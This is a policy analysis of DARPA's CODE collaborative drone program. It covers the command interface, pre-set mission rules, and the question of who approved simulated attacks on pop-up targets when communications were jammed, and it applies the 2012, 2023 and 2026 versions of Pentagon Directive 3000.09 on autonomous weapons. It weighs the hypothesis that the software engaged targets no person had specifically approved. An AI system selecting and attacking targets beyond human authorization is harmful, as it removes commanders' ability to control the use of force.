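The most detailed public description of the command interface dates from June 2016, when it was still a prototype. In DARPA's example, the commander circles some of the aircraft on a screen and says "This is Group 1", then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area". The software turns the circled aircraft into a sub-team, divides the search among them, and gives their old tasks to the rest of the team.

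The commander gives one order to a group and does not steer each aircraft, but a simple order can have effects the commander did not foresee. Moving two drones out of a team of six, for instance, might leave the other four with too much to do. So the researchers worked on how to display a new plan together with its possible effects on other objectives.

"Pre-set mission rules" then determined whether the software carried out the new plan at once or waited for the commander's approval. This gave the software more autonomy than DARPA's 2015 concept, in which the drones made recommendations and the commander approved or rejected them. A commander with a large team might need the software to have that autonomy. In a hypothetical team of 30 aircraft, if each needed one decision every five minutes, the commander would get a request every ten seconds.

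DARPA did not say who would write these rules or what they would cover. A rule that lets drones rearrange a search without approval is very different from one that lets them attack without it, and the 2016 description does not distinguish between them. It is also unknown how closely the interface at Yuma resembled the prototype.

### The powers DARPA reported to Congress

The commander could add objectives, change flight restrictions and authorize the aircraft to engage simulated targets. DARPA listed these powers among the accomplishments of fiscal 2018 in its 2019 report to Congress.

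That last power is the clearest public evidence that a person approved attacks in the CODE tests. But the report does not say whether every attack needed authorization, whether the commander authorized one target at a time or a whole type of target, or what the aircraft did when they could not request authorization. The entry may also predate the late 2018 series.

### One commander is not one person

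DARPA (2019) quoted Wierzbanowski as saying that procedures at the time required at least one operator per drone, while with CODE one operator could command several. This comparison covers only the people directing the drones, and the tests also needed a flight crew and test staff.

Some of those jobs existed only for the test. A combat unit would not need anyone to simulate jammers, but it would still need people to launch, recover and repair the aircraft. Saving labor was a plausible goal of the program, but the public record does not show how much labor CODE would save. DARPA does not appear to have published an estimate of how many people a CODE unit would need, or any measurements of how busy the commander was.

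### Who approved attacks when the link was down

DARPA reported that the aircraft in the late 2018 series engaged planned and pop-up targets in scenarios without communications or GPS. It also reported that cut-off aircraft kept working towards their objectives "without live human direction". It did not say who approved the attacks.

The commander may have approved the targets before the jamming began. This is plausible for targets in the mission plan. A pop-up target was not in the plan, so the commander could at most have approved a type of target beforehand, such as any missile launcher within a certain area.

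The commander may instead have approved them when the link came back. In the system flown in 2017, the effect of simulated jamming depended on each drone's position. If the Yuma tests worked the same way, a drone that found a launcher could have flown out of the jammer's range to request permission, or sent the request through another drone that still had contact. DARPA described communications as "degraded or denied", so in some runs the link may have been weak but usable.

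The software may also have selected the target and engaged it under its preset rules, without a person approving the particular attack.

The report to Congress supports the first two explanations, because it lists authorizing engagements among the commander's powers. The word "live" in DARPA's announcement suggests that the human direction had come earlier, which is consistent with approval in advance but equally consistent with an attack that nobody specifically approved. DARPA had also said in January 2018 that CODE aircraft would engage targets "under established rules of engagement" and under one commander's supervision. Rules of engagement are a military's orders about when its units may use force. They limit what a drone may attack but do not necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

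Planned targets were most likely approved in advance, because somebody had already chosen them when writing the plan. The sources do not show whether pop-up targets were also approved in advance. The preset rules from the Yuma runs would probably show this, or a log of who authorized each engagement and when.

The attacks were also simulated. DARPA did not define "engage", and the testers may have been more interested in whether the drones could find and reach a target than in reproducing the approval process of a real strike. If so, even a run in which nobody approved an attack would be weak evidence of how the military meant to use CODE in combat.

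### What Pentagon policy required

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The version in force during the Yuma flights dated from 2012. The Pentagon had updated it in 2017, but the overall language had changed little, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, could select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected, but it may still find and track possible targets, rank them and decide when to fire. A homing missile can count as semi-autonomous even though nobody controls it after launch.

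CODE was meant to handle lost communications, and the directive had a rule for that situation. Designers had to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft, if it lost communications, would not select and engage targets that an authorized person had not already selected.

Defense Department policy allowed weapons that choose their own targets, but they generally needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before fielding. One exception let autonomous systems use non-lethal electronic attack against equipment without this review. The exception is relevant to CODE because its aircraft practiced jamming as well as strikes. A drone cut off from its commander could therefore have jammed an enemy radar that no person had selected, but a drone designed to bomb that radar would have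 needed the review.

This does not mean that DARPA broke the rules at Yuma. The directive did not apply to unarmed drones, and there is no sign that the Tigersharks carried weapons. CODE was also a research program, and had probably not reached the stage of formal development at which the first senior approval was due. The directive would have mattered more if one of the services had later put CODE on an armed aircraft.

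### How the 2023 revision changed the answer

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and dropped its sentence about lost communications, but another change preserves much of that sentence's effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that requires permission while its link works but selects its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it would need the review.

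The revision also defined the term "specific target group," which the 2012 text had left undefined. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. This matters for the pop-up targets because a commander who approves "any missile launcher in this area" has approved a type of target rather than a specific group.

The table applies both versions to an imaginary armed drone that runs CODE and attacks targets on the ground.

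| What the drone's design allows after it loses contact | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking only targets that a person selected earlier | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Waiting for a link and attacking only after a person selects the target | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Attacking any target of a type that a person approved earlier | Unclear | Autonomous, senior review |
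| Attacking targets with no such approval | Autonomous, senior review | Autonomous, senior review |

Both versions also require a weapon to complete its attack within a time frame that matches the commander's intentions, and the 2023 text adds a geographic area. If the weapon cannot do this, it must stop or get more input from its operator. A drone whose link is jammed cannot get that input, so it would have to stop. The longer the jamming lasts, the more often this limit would apply.

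It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. FedScoop reported that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, so CODE had not gone through it by then. After the revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

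### Changes in 2026

The 2023 text may no longer be current. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

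Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would write the existing review process into law. The draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene or end an attack, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records from Yuma could show how the software chose the pop-up targets.

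CSIS argued that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software, because software increasingly chooses the target while people still read the directive as being about drones and munitions. CODE illustrates the problem because DARPA designed it to move between aircraft. Under the wider definition, reviewers could examine the software itself, including its preset rules, as well as each armed aircraft that used it.

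### The case against CODE and the case for it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized CODE in a 2015 comment in *Nature*. He presented it, along with Fast Lightweight Autonomy, as a sign of how militaries planned to use lethal autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, discussed CODE in his book *Army of None* (2018). Both came out before the Yuma flights, so neither is evidence of what happened there.

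Much of the wider argument is about the directive, but it applies to CODE too. Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, saw the 2012 policy as a rejection of calls for a broad ban. He wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that it set a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that both versions of the directive list degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. CODE's drones were expected to lose their communications link, which would be a fault in most weapons, so a safeguard that depends on the link would be missing when the drones were most likely to need it.

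Defenders reply that autonomy is needed because enemies jam communications. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, argued that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as the US military prepares to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It said the important human judgment comes before the weapon is deployed, when a person authorizes the use of force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* also corrected an officer who had said Pentagon policy required a person to authorize each engagement.

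CODE's defenders can also point out that the older practice was not obviously safer, because a drone that falls back on its programmed mission may strike a launcher's former position regardless of what is there now. A drone with CODE could at least look for the launcher first.

This is a good argument when a person has already selected the launcher, but it is weaker for a pop-up target, because the commander has approved a description and the software has to decide whether a particular object matches it. The commander's decision then depends on the software's ability to tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. The Yuma flights probably did not test that ability, since the plan was to give CODE its simulated targets as finished detections. The flights are therefore poor evidence that approving a type of target in advance would be safe, even if the commander did approve targets that way.
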